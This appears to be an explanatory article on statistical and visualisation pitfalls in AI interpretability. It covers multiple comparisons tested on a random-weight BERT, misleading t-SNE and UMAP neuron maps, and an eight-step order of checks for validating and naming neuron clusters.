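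*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because they had not corrected for multiple comparisons, their analysis found areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper runs a similar test on a BERT model with random weights. It correlates the main directions of variation in each layer with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences, and some correlations have p-values below 0.05.

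A correction should remove those correlations but won't help in every case. A classifier trained on the random model's activations also predicted sentiment to some extent, probably because the activations still reflect which words are in a sentence. The result therefore has to be compared with a random network's as well as with chance.

Statistical significance is also weak evidence that a label fits a cluster. Suppose 10 per cent of 7,000 texts are about law, and so are 13 per cent of the 700 texts in one cluster. The difference has a p-value below 0.01, but "law" would be the wrong label for 87 per cent of the cluster.

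### Why a map of neurons can mislead

Researchers often draw neurons as points on a flat map, with neurons that have similar activations close together. A flat map usually can't show all the distances correctly. For example, four neurons might respond to sport, law, cookery and music, with each equally different from the other three. At most three points on a flat surface can all be the same distance apart. If the four neurons are placed at the corners of a square, those at opposite corners are 41 per cent further apart than neighbours. A reader might conclude that sport is closer to law than to cookery, even though the neurons' activations differ equally.

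Popular mapping methods such as t-SNE and UMAP mainly preserve which points are close neighbours, so larger distances on the map are less reliable. The gap between two clusters, or the size of a cluster, may mean very little. The map can also change with the random starting point or the settings, and it can show clusters when the data has none. Researchers should measure distances in the original data and use the map only as an illustration.

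Even when a map shows the distance between two neurons accurately, that distance only measures how similarly they respond to the chosen texts. Neurons that are close together on the map may not be connected or affect the model's output in the same way, and they could be further apart on a map made from different texts. Some maps instead place neurons by layer and by their number within the layer. That numbering is arbitrary, so the "spatial arrangement" of functions that Yu and colleagues report can only be meaningful across layers.

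### An order for the tests

A researcher with unlabelled clusters can run these checks in the following order. Naming comes late because a plausible name makes a cluster harder to doubt.

| Step | What to do | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set aside whole sources of texts, and decide on the measures and the range of K | Later results don't come from choosing and testing on the same texts |
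| 2 | Repeat the clustering with new starts, on separate halves of the remaining texts and with other values of K | The clusters don't depend on one run, sample or K |
| 3 | Compare with null data that keep the correlations, and look for gaps between clusters | The clusters are separate groups, not slices of a continuum |
| 4 | Run the same texts through a network with random weights | The clusters depend on something the model learned |
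| 5 | Compare with word counts and document embeddings | The activations add information that simpler methods miss |
| 6 | Test on texts matched for length, language and format | The clusters follow subject matter |
| 7 | Name the clusters, then match them with human topics on the texts set aside, correcting for the number of comparisons | Particular clusters correspond to particular topics |
| 8 | Ask people to apply the names to new texts, including near misses and weakly activating ones | The names describe whole clusters, not just their top examples |

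Failing one step doesn't always make a cluster useless. If it fails step 3, the underlying score may still be a good measure of something continuous, such as formality. If it fails step 5 but passes steps 6 to 8, it still provides a sound topic label, though the researcher could have obtained it with less work. A cluster that fails step 6 because it follows language or format needs a different name. None of the steps shows that the model uses the neurons in a group. The researcher can only test that by changing the neurons' activations.
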